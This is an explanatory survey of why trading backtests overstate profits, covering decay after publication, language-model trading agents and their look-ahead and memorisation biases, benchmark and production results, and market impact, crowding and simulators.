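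Suppose an economist tests the news rule on prices up to the end of 2020 and publishes the result at the end of 2025. Any profit that was due to luck should disappear from January 2021, because chance patterns in the old data have no bearing on new prices. Traders who learn of the rule from the article cannot reduce its profits by copying it until 2026. The fall in returns from 2021 to 2025 therefore measures how much of the original profit was luck, and any further fall after publication measures the effect of traders copying the rule.

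McLean and Pontiff compared the returns of 97 predictors of share returns, taken from 80 studies, during and after each study's original sample. For each predictor, they calculated the return from buying the fifth of shares it ranked highest and selling short the fifth it ranked lowest (selling borrowed shares to profit if their price falls). The average return was 0.582 per cent a month in the original sample, 0.402 per cent between the end of the sample and publication, and 0.264 per cent after publication. In a regression that compares each predictor with its own returns in the original sample, returns were 26 per cent lower between the end of the sample and publication, and 58 per cent lower after publication.

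Some traders would have seen a draft before publication, so McLean and Pontiff treat a 26 per cent fall in returns as the most that luck could explain. That leaves a fall of at least 32 per cent of the original return for the effect of publication. They could also reject both the claim that returns vanish after publication and the claim that returns do not fall.

The timing of the decline suggests that luck may account for less than 26 per cent. Profits due to luck should disappear as soon as the sample ends, but returns in the first 12 months after the sample ended were about the same as before. The decline came later and was largest in the third and fourth years after publication. McLean and Pontiff warn that dividing the data this finely makes the estimates less reliable.

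A bigger problem for the method is that trading became cheaper and hedge funds grew over these decades, which could have eroded returns even if nobody had read the journals. Since the months after publication always come last, such a trend would look like an effect of publication. McLean and Pontiff therefore compared each predictor with the others in the same month, which removes the effect of any change that influenced all of them equally. The total decline after publication was still 53 per cent, but the additional decline at publication shrank from 18.7 basis points a month to 13.1, or from 32 to about 23 per cent of the original return. The 32 per cent is therefore not a lower bound. Even the smaller figure could include the effects of outside changes that influenced some predictors more than others.

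The estimates also changed as the study grew. In a draft covering 82 predictors, McLean and Pontiff (2013) attributed a decline of about 10 per cent to luck, which was not statistically different from zero. They put the total decline after publication at 35 per cent, leaving 25 per cent attributable to publication, which is within the range of the later estimates. The estimate for luck more than doubled in the published paper.

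Trading data support the idea that investors copied the research. After publication, trading volume rose in the shares it covered, and short selling of the shares that a predictor ranked low rose relative to short selling of those it ranked high. Returns after publication were also lower for predictors based on shares that are cheap and easy to trade, where imitators could act most freely. Luck in the original sample would not obviously produce any of these patterns.

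Only this study has good evidence of a reaction, but it shows many traders responding to a public article. A fund that keeps its rule secret might avoid that response and still move prices with its own orders. The returns are also calculated from share prices, mostly with equal weight on every stock, so small companies count as much as large ones, and a fund with a billion dollars could not have earned those averages.

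### Do most published strategies replicate?

Harvey and Liu's corrections for multiple testing, described earlier, imply that many published factors (characteristics used to explain or predict share returns) are false discoveries. But according to Liu's summary, Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen (2023) examined 153 factors in 93 countries and found that most replicate out of sample. Testing factors in foreign markets is a good way to check for luck, because an accident in American share prices has little reason to recur elsewhere. It is less useful for checking whether imitation erodes profits, since traders abroad can read the same journals.

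Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen's result is compatible with a large decline in returns after publication. A factor replicates if it still earns a reliable return, even one much smaller than the original. They found that the strongest factors weakened after publication, but considered this consistent with investors learning the true size of the return. For example, if most factors earn about 3 per cent a year and a new one earned 8 per cent in its sample, a sensible investor would expect something in between. A later return of 5 per cent would then confirm the factor, although advertising it at 8 per cent would have misled buyers.

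The disagreement over causes is harder to settle. Liu reports that Falck and colleagues (2022) found a decline of about 43 per cent after publication and attributed most of it to overfitting. McLean and Pontiff found a 58 per cent decline and, in their main estimate, attributed more than half of it to publication. If Falck and colleagues are right, funds could avoid most of the shortfall by testing strategies more strictly before launch. But if publication is the main cause, even a flawless backtest of a published strategy would overstate its future profits, because the backtest covers years when fewer people knew about the strategy.

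## Do language-model trading agents escape these failures?

A language-model trading agent uses a large language model to choose trades. Its developers still run the kind of search that produced the lucky rules in earlier examples, trying different prompts, models and settings and keeping what works. They do this even though the model has learned from a vast body of text and can trade without being fitted to past prices. In *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 18 hand-picked studies and found that the developers of one agent, FinMem, chose its risk setting by checking which one earned the most in the test period. They found no study that corrected its results for the number of configurations tried.

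Language models also introduce a source of look-ahead bias that older trading programs did not have, because their training text may include news and commentary about the months covered by the backtest.

### From prompt to order

In the November preprint *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) tested agents with a backtest called rta-bench-1. At every fifth market close, the program writes a prompt in three parts. The first describes the market, including recent trends and expected volatility. The second lists the agent's cash and holdings. The third lists 56 large US companies, with each one's recent returns, how far its share price is from its average, and up to three headlines from the past 72 hours.

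The model replies with a list of orders, such as putting 10 per cent of the account into one company and selling half of its holding in another. The program fills the orders at the next morning's opening price and deducts trading costs. Each account starts with $100,000, holds at most ten stocks and cannot sell short.

Other agents have more complex designs. TradingAgents, for example, splits the work among several model instances that act as analysts, traders and risk managers. In every design, though, ordinary software controls what information the model receives and how its answer is used, so a backtest measures the model and this software together.

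### A headline that arrives too early

Wang used a rule much like the news rule to show how a small dating error creates a profit. Wang's rule buys a share for one day after a headline reports that a company has beaten forecasts or raised its outlook, and sells short after a miss or a cut.

Suppose a company reports at 16:05, five minutes after the market closes, and its shares open 3 per cent higher the next morning. Many backtests match headlines to prices by calendar date. They would pair this report with the 16:00 closing price, let the rule buy at that price and credit it with the 3 per cent gain. No trader could have done this, because the report had not been released at 16:00.

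On data from 2026, the rule earned 32.0 basis points per trade when Wang matched headlines by date and traded from one close to the next, but lost 6.7 when he replayed them by publication time and traded from the next opening price. The difference came from the 178 headlines published after the close. Trades on those headlines earned an average of 103.0 basis points with the first method and lost 8.3 with the second. If each of those headlines led to one trade, the other 266 trades lost about 16 basis points each even with the more favorable first method.

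A tester can check for such leaks by replacing all prices and headlines after a chosen day with random ones. If this changes anything the agent saw up to that day, information from the future has reached it. Wang tested this check by planting 48 leaks. It caught all of them when the chosen days were ones on which the agent made decisions, but missed 12 when they were at fixed points in the period, because a leak that lasts one evening shows up only on a decision day.

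### A model that remembers the test period

Dating headlines carefully cannot remove what the model learned in training. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, how individual shares had moved over 20-day windows in 2022, without giving it any data. The rank correlation between its guesses and the real movements was 0.69, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no relation. It got the direction right 75 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for always guessing the more common direction.

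For periods after its training data ended, the correlation was 0.25 (95 per cent interval −0.05 to 0.55), so the model may have had no ability to predict. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also had fairly good recall of 2022, with a correlation of 0.52, but the small open model Llama 3.2 3B did not, at 0.06.

To limit the agents' use of memory, Wang ran each period both with real company names and blind. The blind runs replaced company names with codes and dates with day numbers, and rescaled every price to start at 100. In 43 matched pairs, the named runs returned 1.3 percentage points more on average, mostly because the agents held more of the market. Seeing the real names did not improve GPT-5.6 Luna's forecasts. The model could recall 2022 when asked directly but apparently did not use that memory to trade.

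That may not hold for other agents or prompts. Blind play also leaves clues, since an agent could recognize the 2020 crash without a date from a fall of a third in 23 trading days. Xu and colleagues add that a failed recall test doesn't prove the model lacks the information, and that comparing results before and after a cutoff also compares two different markets.

### Ninety-one runs in three markets

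Wang's main experiment tested six models in three periods: a rising market from January to November 2026, the falling market of 2022, and the crash and rebound of 2020. Memory could have helped every model in the two earlier periods, because all six training cutoffs came after them. Three of the models had cutoffs before 2026 began, so their training data could not have included the latest period. The table compares the average return of the 48 blind runs with that of SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies.

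| | Blind runs per period | 2026 | 2022 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6 | 7.8% | −3.7% | 0.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4 | 6.3% | −8.4% | 13.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 7.2% | −5.3% | 16.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 8.1% | 0.4% | 25.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1 | 2.4% | 1.4% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3 | −0.6% | −1.6% | 10.6% |
| SPY | – | 12.1% | −18.6% | 17.2% |
| Trend-following rule | – | 19.0% | −5.9% | 67.4% |

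All six models lost less than SPY in 2022, which could pass for skill. But they held only 44 per cent of their money in shares that year, and anyone who keeps half an account in cash will lose about half as much in a falling market. Wang separated the two with a regression on each run's daily returns:

r = α + b₁ × market + b₂ × size + b₃ × growth + b₄ × momentum + error

Here r is the agent's return minus the return on short-term government debt. The four factors are the returns from holding the market, small companies, growth companies and recent winners, and each b measures the agent's exposure to one of them. Alpha (α) is the return the factors don't explain, which might reflect skill in choosing shares.

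None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. In the median run, exposure accounted for 78 per cent of the return. This share is based on the absolute size of each part, so it would be 75 per cent for a run that gained 6 points from the market and lost 2 through a negative alpha.

No single run had a significant alpha, but that is only weak evidence against an edge. A year of daily returns gives a standard error of about 7 per cent a year, so an agent would have needed an alpha of roughly 14 per cent to reach significance. The average alpha over all runs is more informative. It was −2.3 per cent a year, with an interval from −4.7 to 0.1, which leaves little room for a general edge, although one model could still have a modest one. Contamination is a poor explanation for these results, because if the agents' memory of 2020 and 2022 had any effect, it should have helped them.

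For a larger sample, Wang compared each of the 9,101 purchases and sales with the same trade in a random company from the same sector on the same day. The agents' trades ranked at the 54th percentile on average, compared with the 50th expected from an agent with no skill. The shares they sold beat SPY by 0.32 per cent over the next five days. In the crash of 2020, they cut their holdings from 69 per cent of the account at the market's peak to 14 per cent at its low, and by the end of June they had bought back only part of what they had sold.

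All five models that traded regularly favoured companies with positive headlines, yet headline tone had a correlation of only 0.004 with returns over the following week. When Wang hid the headlines from two of the models, their returns changed by an average of −0.3 percentage points, with an interval from −3.4 to 2.7. The headlines might therefore still have a small value that the experiment could not detect.

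Wang also reports that a simple trend-following rule made more money than every agent in 2026 and 2020. This comparison has the selection problem described earlier, because trend following was the best of the five textbook rules he tried. In 2026 the other four returned between −6.5 and 4.9 per cent, and four of the six models beat all of them. His list of companies also favours any strategy that holds past winners, because it contains today's largest firms, which returned 40.1 per cent in 2020 when held in equal amounts.

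A single run is weak evidence of how well a model trades. Pairs of runs that differed only in their random seed, which here sets the companies' codes, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. In 2026 one run of GPT-5.6 Luna returned 1.5 per cent and a rerun with the same seed returned 16.1 per cent, well above SPY. A developer who published only the second run could have claimed that the agent beat the market.

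The experiment covers general-purpose agents without their own data, trading large US companies once a week. News may be more useful in other settings. According to Wang's summary, Lopez-Lira and Tang (2026) found that a language model's scores for headlines published after its training cutoff predicted returns, especially for small companies.

### What longer backtests show

Most studies that reported good results used short periods. Of ten studies in Xu and colleagues' review that used real prices and gave complete dates, eight had no continuous test lasting a year. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2026) extended the tests of two agents, FinMem and FinAgent, to two decades and over 100 companies, including some that had since been delisted.

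The first experiment repeated a published test of the trading agent FinMem on Tesla shares between October 2022 and April 2023. FinMem's developers had reported a return of 61.8 per cent. In the repeat, the agent returned 19.9 per cent with GPT-4o-mini and 5.3 per cent with the larger GPT-4o. Both returns were still better than holding Tesla shares, which lost 20.5 per cent.

The advantage mostly disappeared in the longer tests. On randomly chosen companies, buying and holding had an average Sharpe ratio of 0.32, against 0.09 for FinAgent and −0.25 for FinMem. When the tests used companies whose shares had recently risen, FinAgent earned 14.0 per cent a year, against 9.9 per cent for buying and holding, but its average Sharpe ratio was again lower. The models' training data probably covered many of these years, which should have helped their results.

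Li and colleagues concluded that the agents were too cautious in rising markets and too aggressive in falling ones, where they lost heavily. Wang's agents were also too cautious in 2026, but in 2022 they held so much cash that they lost less than the market. The two studies used different models and software, so language models may differ in how much risk they take in a falling market.

### Tests on current prices

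Testing an agent on today's market prevents both kinds of leak, because neither the headlines nor the model can contain tomorrow's prices. Several benchmarks now do this and are called live, although some involve no real orders. In *LiveTradeBench*, which is paper trading in the terms used here, Yu, Li and You (2025) gave 21 models current prices and news for 50 days and let them divide an imaginary account among US shares or bets on a prediction market. They assumed that the trades would not move prices, and their formula for the account's value omits trading costs.

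LiveTradeBench tested 21 language models over 50 trading days and found that a model's rank on a popular chatbot leaderboard did not predict its trading results. Luck alone could produce that finding. Among 21 independent agents with no skill, the highest annualized Sharpe ratio over 50 trading days would average about 4.3. The real agents traded the same assets, so they were not independent. This lowers the figure but also makes the models harder to tell apart.

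*AI-Trader* (2025) covers US shares, Chinese shares and cryptocurrencies. Its agents must find all their information with software tools, without human help, so it tests research as well as trading. But nobody can rerun these live tests. *AlphaForgeBench* (2026) argues that live results cover only one period, and that a model can trade quite differently from run to run even on settings meant to make its answers repeatable.

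HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026) reports a larger spread of results from a six-week test that began in April. Ten models each managed $100,000 in currencies, precious metals and a share index. They included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Grok-4.1 Fast, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 Plus and DeepSeek V3.2. Qwen gained 9.9 per cent and DeepSeek lost 15.1 per cent. The school did not specify whether the money was real, and it credited both Qwen and Kimi with the best return.

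Chance alone could explain the gap of 25 percentage points. Over six weeks, ten unskilled agents with independent returns would spread that far on average if each account had a volatility of about 24 per cent a year, which trading with borrowed money can easily produce. The school warned against treating six weeks of results as a measure of long-term ability.

### A paper account that beat the market

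One result looks much better. *Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models assess company news and the economy, and fixed software turns their reports into a portfolio. Its paper-trading account gained 34.5 per cent between 11 March and 28 August, while SPY gained 14.4 per cent.

No language model contributed to that return. Throughout the period the account ran on deterministic fallbacks, the fixed calculations that replace the models' reports when no usable reply is available. The software bought the ten or so stocks that had risen most over the previous one to three months. The account also took much more risk than SPY. Its largest fall from a peak was 26.8 per cent, against 6.3 per cent for SPY, and its Sharpe ratio was lower.

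Jia and colleagues then replayed the period with the language models switched on. The versions with and without the models returned between 55.5 and 58.7 per cent, and the differences were within the range of chance. Keeping a fixed 5 per cent of the account in cash gave nearly the same return as letting a model choose the cash reserve. The size of these returns is also doubtful, because the replay returned 25.8 percentage points more than the actual paper-trading account over the dates they shared. The system may have a good momentum rule, which a longer record could test, but there is no sign that the language models improved it.

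### Two fleets of agents

The largest record comes from a company that ran agents for its customers. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) describe two fleets of agents that their laboratory built. In the first, 3,505 accounts, all using the model Qwen3-235B, traded real money in 12 memecoins (cryptocurrencies that usually begin as jokes) for 21 days in February and March. The median account ended with 49 per cent of its starting value, and only 16 per cent of accounts made a profit.

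Fees alone could explain losses of this size. The platform charged 2.3 per cent on every trade, so an account that traded its whole balance about 30 times would lose half of it to fees. The fleet's results are therefore better evidence about that market than about what the model could do in one with lower fees.

From June to August, the second fleet traded perpetual futures, which are contracts that follow the price of an asset and never expire. About 100 agents were active at a time, nearly all running Qwen3.7-Plus. Over four days in August, 41 per cent of the fleet's completed trades made money, compared with 50 per cent for a sample of ordinary traders on the same exchange.

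That comparison is weaker than it looks because the fleet completed only 353 trades in those four days, and trades made on the same day tend to win or lose together. Barton and colleagues estimate that ignoring this correlation makes their intervals about 2.5 times too narrow. With that correction, the 9-point gap is about 1.4 standard errors, which chance could easily produce.

Most of the accounts were also paper accounts, which paid nothing for slippage (the gap between the expected and the actual price) or for holding positions, so the fleet probably looked better than it would have with real money. The evidence of losses is firmer over a longer period, from 8 June to 26 July, when the fleet lost $217,000, mostly on paper. It would have lost $148,000 even without trading fees.

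The software around the model strongly influenced what the agents did. They saw a list of the three assets that had risen most, and bought the third-ranked asset about 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was not on the list. The risk setting that users chose largely determined how much the agents borrowed. The median trade used five times the agent's own stake in both calm and volatile markets, and the 3 per cent of positions that the exchange forcibly closed accounted for 74 per cent of gross losses. Adding automatic exits at a fixed loss or gain would have improved the average result by 39 basis points per position, but none of the 16 exit rules the researchers tried made the agents profitable overall.

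These fleets used Qwen models, and Wang tested small to mid-size ones, so neither record shows how the most capable models of late 2026 would trade. However, Barton and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5 and two Qwen models 416 situations recorded from the fleet. All three models' choices fell short of the best available one by an average of about 264 basis points. Claude Fable 5 was more consistent when asked the same question again but cost about 25 times as much as Qwen3.7-Plus. The researchers stress that this was a replay of seven days and cannot show whether a stronger model would earn more in live trading.

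A replay also tests each agent alone. In the first fleet, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought the same memecoin within one hour on 1 March, with 441 purchases in the busiest minute. A backtest of any one account would take the price as given and miss the effect of hundreds of other accounts buying based on the same model's output.

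## How does a trader's own activity change the market?

A backtest takes recorded prices as given, which can mislead a trader because of market impact, crowding or adaptation. Market impact is the change in price caused by the trader's own orders. Crowding occurs when many traders hold the same positions, so one trader's purchases and sales change the others' profits. Adaptation occurs when other traders learn to recognise a strategy and change their own trading to profit from it. Researchers have measured the impact of millions of orders, but most of the evidence on crowding comes from a few episodes of sudden losses, and direct evidence on adaptation is scarce.

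### From one order to a moving price

A large order soon exhausts the limit order book. Maitrier, Loeper and colleagues (2025), in *The "double" square-root law*, studied Tokyo Stock Exchange records that identify the trader behind every order. For the most liquid shares, the amount waiting at the best price was typically about one ten-thousandth of a day's trading. A fund that wants to buy 4 per cent of the daily volume needs about 400 times that amount, so it splits its purchase into many small child orders, which together make up a metaorder. In Tokyo, a metaorder for 10 per cent of the daily volume typically took about 90 minutes.

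Splitting the order gives sellers time to refill the book, but they charge higher prices. A market maker (a firm that continually offers to buy and to sell) may raise its price because it has run short of the shares it just sold, suspects that the buyer knows something, or expects more buyers to follow. Maitrier and colleagues found that the warier firms raised their next selling price by at least 2 per cent of the share's daily volatility (the typical size of its daily price move). If that volatility is 2 per cent, the increase is at least 4 basis points. The increases became smaller as a firm made more sales in a row.

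A buy order too small to use up the best offer has no immediate effect on the price, but Maitrier and colleagues found that the price had risen, on average, by the time the market had traded the same quantity again. A backtest that fills orders from the recorded book and deducts the cost leaves out this later rise.

Once the fund stops buying, the price falls part of the way back. Bucci, Benzaquen and colleagues (2019), in *Slow decay of impact in equity markets*, tracked prices after about 8 million metaorders in US shares. By the end of the day, impact had fallen to about two thirds of its peak on average, and it kept falling over the following weeks. Its final level is uncertain because institutions often keep buying the same share for days, and ordinary price movements soon obscure the effect. After an adjustment for the repeated buying, one fitted curve levelled off at roughly a third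 of the peak and another fell to zero. *Generating realistic metaorders from public data* (2025) notes that permanent and decaying impact call for radically different trading schedules.

### The square-root law

Across many markets, the average impact of a metaorder approximately follows one formula:

impact = Y × daily volatility × √(order size / daily volume)

Impact here is the price change between the start and the end of the metaorder, and Y is a constant, commonly about 0.5. With Y at 0.5 and a daily volatility of 2 per cent, an order for 1 per cent of a share's daily volume moves its price by 10 basis points, and an order four times as large moves it by 20. The formula has no term for speed, and Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth (2026), in *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law*, stress that buying the same quantity ten times more slowly has about the same impact.

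Since nobody can observe how the price would have moved without a given order, researchers average over many orders. If an order executed over a day moves the price by 10 basis points, and the price varies by 200 basis points a day for other reasons, the average needs about 1,600 independent orders to reach twice its standard error. The average may also include price rises that the trader predicted and that would have happened anyway.

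*Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?* (Sato and Kanazawa, 2024) tests the square-root law stock by stock, using data from every account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2012 to 2019. It treats each run of purchases, or of sales, by the same trader as a metaorder. This gives 2,299 cases with over 100,000 metaorders each, although many companies appear twice because the exchange reassigned its account numbers in 2015. For each case, the paper estimates the exponent on order size that best fits the price impact, which should be 0.5 if the law is exact. The average was 0.489, with a standard deviation of 0.071 across cases.

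Sato and Kanazawa then simulated prices that obey the square-root law exactly and estimated the power in the same way. The average was again 0.489, with a standard deviation of 0.062. Sampling error therefore explains most of the variation between shares, and any real differences would have a standard deviation of only about 0.035. They also found no relationship between the power and the distribution of a share's order sizes, which contradicts two theories in which the power depends on that distribution.

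This is strong evidence for one exchange. Zarinelli, Treccani and colleagues (2014), in *Beyond the square root*, disputed the law's generality using almost 7 million US metaorders. They found that a square root fits well only over about a hundredfold range of order sizes, while a logarithm fits over an almost 100,000-fold range, and that the speed and duration of trading affect price impact separately. Using the same database, Bucci and colleagues found that impact follows a square root for orders between 0.1 and 10 per cent of daily volume and is nearly proportional to size for smaller ones. The law is therefore a good approximation for the orders that large funds usually place, but it is unreliable for orders of very different sizes.

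Vasaikar (2026), in *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, estimated that price impact in Apple shares grows with order size raised to the power 0.50, with an interval from 0.32 to 0.66. The result adds little to the case for a universal law because the study covers one company and Vasaikar inferred metaorders from one-sided bursts of anonymous trading, so each may combine the orders of several traders.

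### Why a square root?

One explanation is that most potential sellers do not show their orders. Suppose few would sell at the current price, and the number of shares available at each higher price grows in proportion to its distance from the current price. The total available within a distance d is then Γd²/2, the area of a triangle, where Γ measures how quickly the supply grows. To buy Q shares, a trader has to push the price up by d = √(2Q/Γ). In this account, impact is mechanical, so an order placed at random would move the price as much as one based on inside knowledge. However, Bouchaud and colleagues concede that the detailed version of the model produces a square root only when a trader accounts for a large fraction of the market, whereas the observed law also holds when that fraction is small.

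Many economists instead attribute impact to information, since a purchase may reveal that the buyer expects the price to rise. Maitrier and colleagues tested this by randomly reassigning the traders' identities in the Tokyo records while leaving the orders and prices unchanged. The resulting artificial metaorders followed the same square-root law as the real ones. This is good evidence against theories in which other traders detect a particular metaorder and respond to it. It is weaker evidence against information-based explanations in general, because traders who cannot tell informed orders from uninformed ones would react the same way to both.

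Julius Bonart proposed a third explanation in *Diffusive in plain sight* (2026). Prices roughly follow a random walk, whose typical distance from its starting point grows with the square root of the number of steps. If each trader's impact also accumulates like a random walk, it should grow with the square root of the number of child orders. Bouchaud and colleagues object that this gives the typical size of the movement but not its average direction, because a random walk is as likely to go down as up, while buying pushes prices up on average.

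*Order Splitting and Liquidity Replenishment Are Jointly Necessary for the Square-Root Law* (2026) tests the law's cause in an agent-based model by switching off one mechanism at a time. It concludes that the law requires both split orders and an order book that refills, though this may not hold for real traders. The cause affects how far the law can be treated as an invariant. The law should survive new strategies if it follows from how supply is spread across prices, but if it depends on how well traders detect one another, better detection could change it.

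### How much money a strategy can use

Impact limits a strategy's capacity, the amount of money it can profitably trade. Suppose the news rule has a gross edge of 20 basis points, meaning that it earns this much per trade before any impact. The share's daily volatility is 2 per cent, Y is 0.5, and x is the order size as a fraction of daily volume. The peak impact in basis points is

0.5 × 200 × √x = 100√x

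The fund pays less than this on average because it buys its first shares before the price has moved far. If the price follows a square-root curve during the purchase, as Maitrier and colleagues found for all but the longest metaorders, the average cost is two thirds of the peak. The profit is then

profit = daily volume × x × (20 − 66.7√x) basis points

The profit is greatest when 100√x equals 20, at an order of 4 per cent of daily volume. At that size, the fund's own buying has pushed the price up by the full 20 basis points, so the fund expects no profit from buying another share. The total profit falls to zero when 66.7√x equals 20, at 9 per cent of daily volume. The table shows the results for a share with $1 billion of trading a day.

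| Order, share of daily volume | Average cost, basis points | Profit after impact | Profit in a backtest without impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.7 | $13,300 | $20,000 |
| 2% | 9.4 | $21,100 | $40,000 |
| 4% | 13.3 | $26,700 | $80,000 |
| 6% | 16.3 | $22,000 | $120,000 |
| 9% | 20.0 | $0 | $180,000 |

A backtest that ignores price impact records a gain of 20 basis points on an order of any size, so the reported profit grows without limit as the fund invests more. This error doesn't show up in the Sharpe ratio, which stays the same when every gain and loss grows in proportion.

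The best order size rises with the square of the edge and falls with the squares of Y and the volatility, which makes it sensitive to errors in all three. If overfitting has doubled the apparent edge to 20 basis points and the true figure is 10, the best size is 1 per cent of daily volume, and a fund that trades 4 per cent will lose money. If the edge really is 20 basis points but Y is 0.84, the average Sato and Kanazawa found, profit is greatest at 1.4 per cent of daily volume and falls to zero at 3.2 per cent. The example also leaves out the cost of selling. If the price returns to normal before the fund sells, the fund pays for impact twice, and with an edge of 20 basis points and Y at 0.5 the two sizes fall to 1 and 2.25 per cent.

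### When many funds trade the same pattern

Firms that search the same data with similar methods are likely to find the same patterns, so each can calculate its own impact correctly and still overestimate its profit. Bucci and colleagues treat all the metaorders in a share on one day as a single order, with sales subtracted from purchases. If two funds each buy the 4 per cent that would be best for one alone, their average cost rises to 18.9 basis points, and each fund's profit falls from $26,700 to about $4,600. If a third fund of the same size joined them, all three would lose money.

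Selling is more dangerous because funds may not be able to choose when to do it. A fund that has to raise cash sells the shares it owns and buys back those it has sold short. This moves prices against every fund with similar positions. Those that trade with borrowed money may then have to sell too, which causes further losses.

The best-known case is August 2007, when many US funds that used computer models to trade shares lost heavily within a few days. In *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, the economists Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo argued that at least one large fund had sold its positions quickly, forcing similar funds to sell. They could not see the funds' trades, so they inferred this from the returns of a simple simulated strategy. Prices soon recovered much of their losses, which fits temporary selling pressure better than a lasting change in the companies' value.

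A smaller episode in October 2025 looked similar. Finance News Network's *Systematic Hedge Funds Face October Losses* cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that funds trading by algorithm lost about 1.8 per cent in four trading days. They lost on both the shares they owned and those they had sold short, while the main US share indices reached record highs. Funds closing the same positions together can explain losses on both sides, which a general fall in the market cannot. The funds were still up about 11 per cent for the year.

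The effects of crowding are often harder to separate from those of outside events. NDTV Profit's *Quant Models Went Haywire As Chinese Stocks Crashed And Rallied* reports that over two weeks in early 2024, large Chinese funds fell an average of 12 percentage points behind the index they were meant to beat. Many had bought shares in small companies outside the index, and some had borrowed heavily. When those shares fell, the funds' selling drove them down further. But the government was also buying shares and restricting short selling, which would have disrupted models trained on earlier data even without crowding.

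The losses of autumn 2026 also had mixed causes. cash.ch's *Marktchaos* (2026) reports that Greg Eisner, who runs the hedge fund Engineers Gate, warned clients about funds with supposedly different strategies abandoning the same positions at once. According to Dagens PS's *Hedgefonderna blöder efter börsraset* (2026), Goldman Sachs thought that hedge funds' selling had contributed to the turmoil. But technology shares were falling steeply, so funds that owned them would have lost money even without crowding.

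These reports rely on banks and fund managers, who see only part of the market. Order records provide more systematic evidence that institutions trade alike. Zarinelli and colleagues found signs that metaorders executed in the same period tend to go in the same direction, and Bucci and colleagues found that the resulting imbalances between buying and selling persist for weeks. Neither result shows whether the institutions were following the same strategy or how much they would lose if many sold at once.

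### When others learn the strategy

Adaptation requires other traders to notice a pattern in someone's orders. *Model-Free Passive Execution via Order-Level Shadowing* (Maciejewski, 2026) describes one old technique, quote matching. Suppose a fund places a large order to buy at $100.00. A quote matcher bids $100.01 and buys first. If the price rises, the quote matcher profits. If it starts to fall, the quote matcher can sell to the fund at $100.00 and lose one cent a share. The fund waits longer for its shares or pays more. The quote matcher's risk is that the fund cancels its order before the quote matcher can sell to it.

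Metaorders are harder to spot because they consist of small anonymous orders. Bouchaud and colleagues estimate how long detection would take from the direction of trades alone. If other trades are buys or sells at random, the surplus of buys over sells after n trades varies by about √n. A buyer who accounts for a fraction p of trades adds about pn to the surplus, which stands out only after about 1/p² trades. That is 100 trades for a buyer with 10 per cent of the market and 10,000 for one with 1 per cent. In real markets buys tend to follow buys, and if this tendency is strong, detecting the 1 per cent buyer takes about a million trades. Trading firms can also use clues such as the size and timing of orders, so they may detect a buyer sooner.

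Bouchaud and colleagues report that their firm has repeatedly looked for signs that the market reacts specifically to its metaorders and has found very little. This is useful evidence from a large trader, although some of it is unpublished and the firm has good reason to disguise its orders. Detection could even help a large buyer, because sellers who notice the buyer may come forward. Maitrier and colleagues offer this as one explanation for their finding that impact stops growing after about 50 child orders.

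The reactions described so far happen within hours or days. Competitors who study a strategy for months might also learn to buy ahead of it. The decline in returns after academic publication does not measure this effect, because those strategies were public. A fund could test for it by trading its strategy in a random half of the shares it follows and comparing how other traders behave in the two halves. The fund would give up profit in the shares it left alone, and rivals who learned the pattern in one half might start to anticipate it in the other, which would hide the difference.

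## Can a simulator reproduce the market's reaction to a new trader?

Measuring market impact by trading costs a fund money. A simulator would be a cheaper way to measure it if the simulated market reacted to the fund's orders as the real one does. *LOB-Impact Benchmark* (Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five neural networks trained on real order messages. All five reacted to a new trader, but the price moved several times too far and did not recover credibly afterwards. Other simulators produce a more plausible price path, largely because their designers specified it in advance.

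### What happens after the strategy places an order

Suppose the news rule sends an order for 500 shares to a simulated exchange. Most simulators fill it from the order book in much the same way. They differ in how they generate the orders that follow, and each method assumes that a different part of the market stays the same.

| Design | Source of the next orders | What it assumes to be invariant |
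|---|---|---|
| Historical replay | The recorded orders | Every other trader's orders |
| Replay with an impact formula | The recorded orders, with shifted prices | The recorded orders relative to the shifted price, and the formula |
| Statistical order-flow model | Random draws at rates estimated from data | The rate of each type of order, given the state of the book or recent events |
| Agent-based model | Simulated traders | The traders' rules and the mix of traders |
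| Generative model | A neural network's predictions | The relationship between recent orders and the next one |

A replay can include an order's immediate effect on the price, but not how the market would actually recover from it. In the replay by Balch and colleagues, the price drifted back after a purchase because the recorded orders that followed were priced for a market in which that purchase never happened.

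Some market replays restore the whole order book after each trade. In *Mixture-of-Experts for Cryptocurrency Order Execution*, a program had to sell 20 units when the median book showed bids for 20.9, so a single sale could use up nearly all the visible demand without affecting the next book. Selling everything immediately cost 0.21 basis points, less than selling in equal slices (0.39) or using any of the learned strategies. This ranking partly reflects an artificial rule that made sales in the last two steps start at the fifth-best bid. A program trained in such a simulator adapts to the simulator's rules as well as to the recorded market.

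Adding an impact formula can correct the average effect. For example, whenever an order uses up the best offer, the simulator can raise all later prices permanently or make part of the increase fade. The simulated reaction is only as accurate as the formula, and running the simulator cannot reveal an error in it.

A statistical model generates new orders at random. The simplest kind keeps the rate of each type of order constant at each distance from the midpoint. A queue-reactive model estimates how the rates vary with the number of shares waiting, so the 500-share purchase affects later orders. But once the book returns to normal, the purchase has no further effect on the orders the model generates.

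*The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility II* (2025) describes a generator whose simulated trades reproduce the square-root law when grouped into artificial metaorders. This is a useful check on the order flow, but it doesn't test how the simulated market reacts to orders added from outside. The paper leaves the decay of impact after a metaorder for later work.

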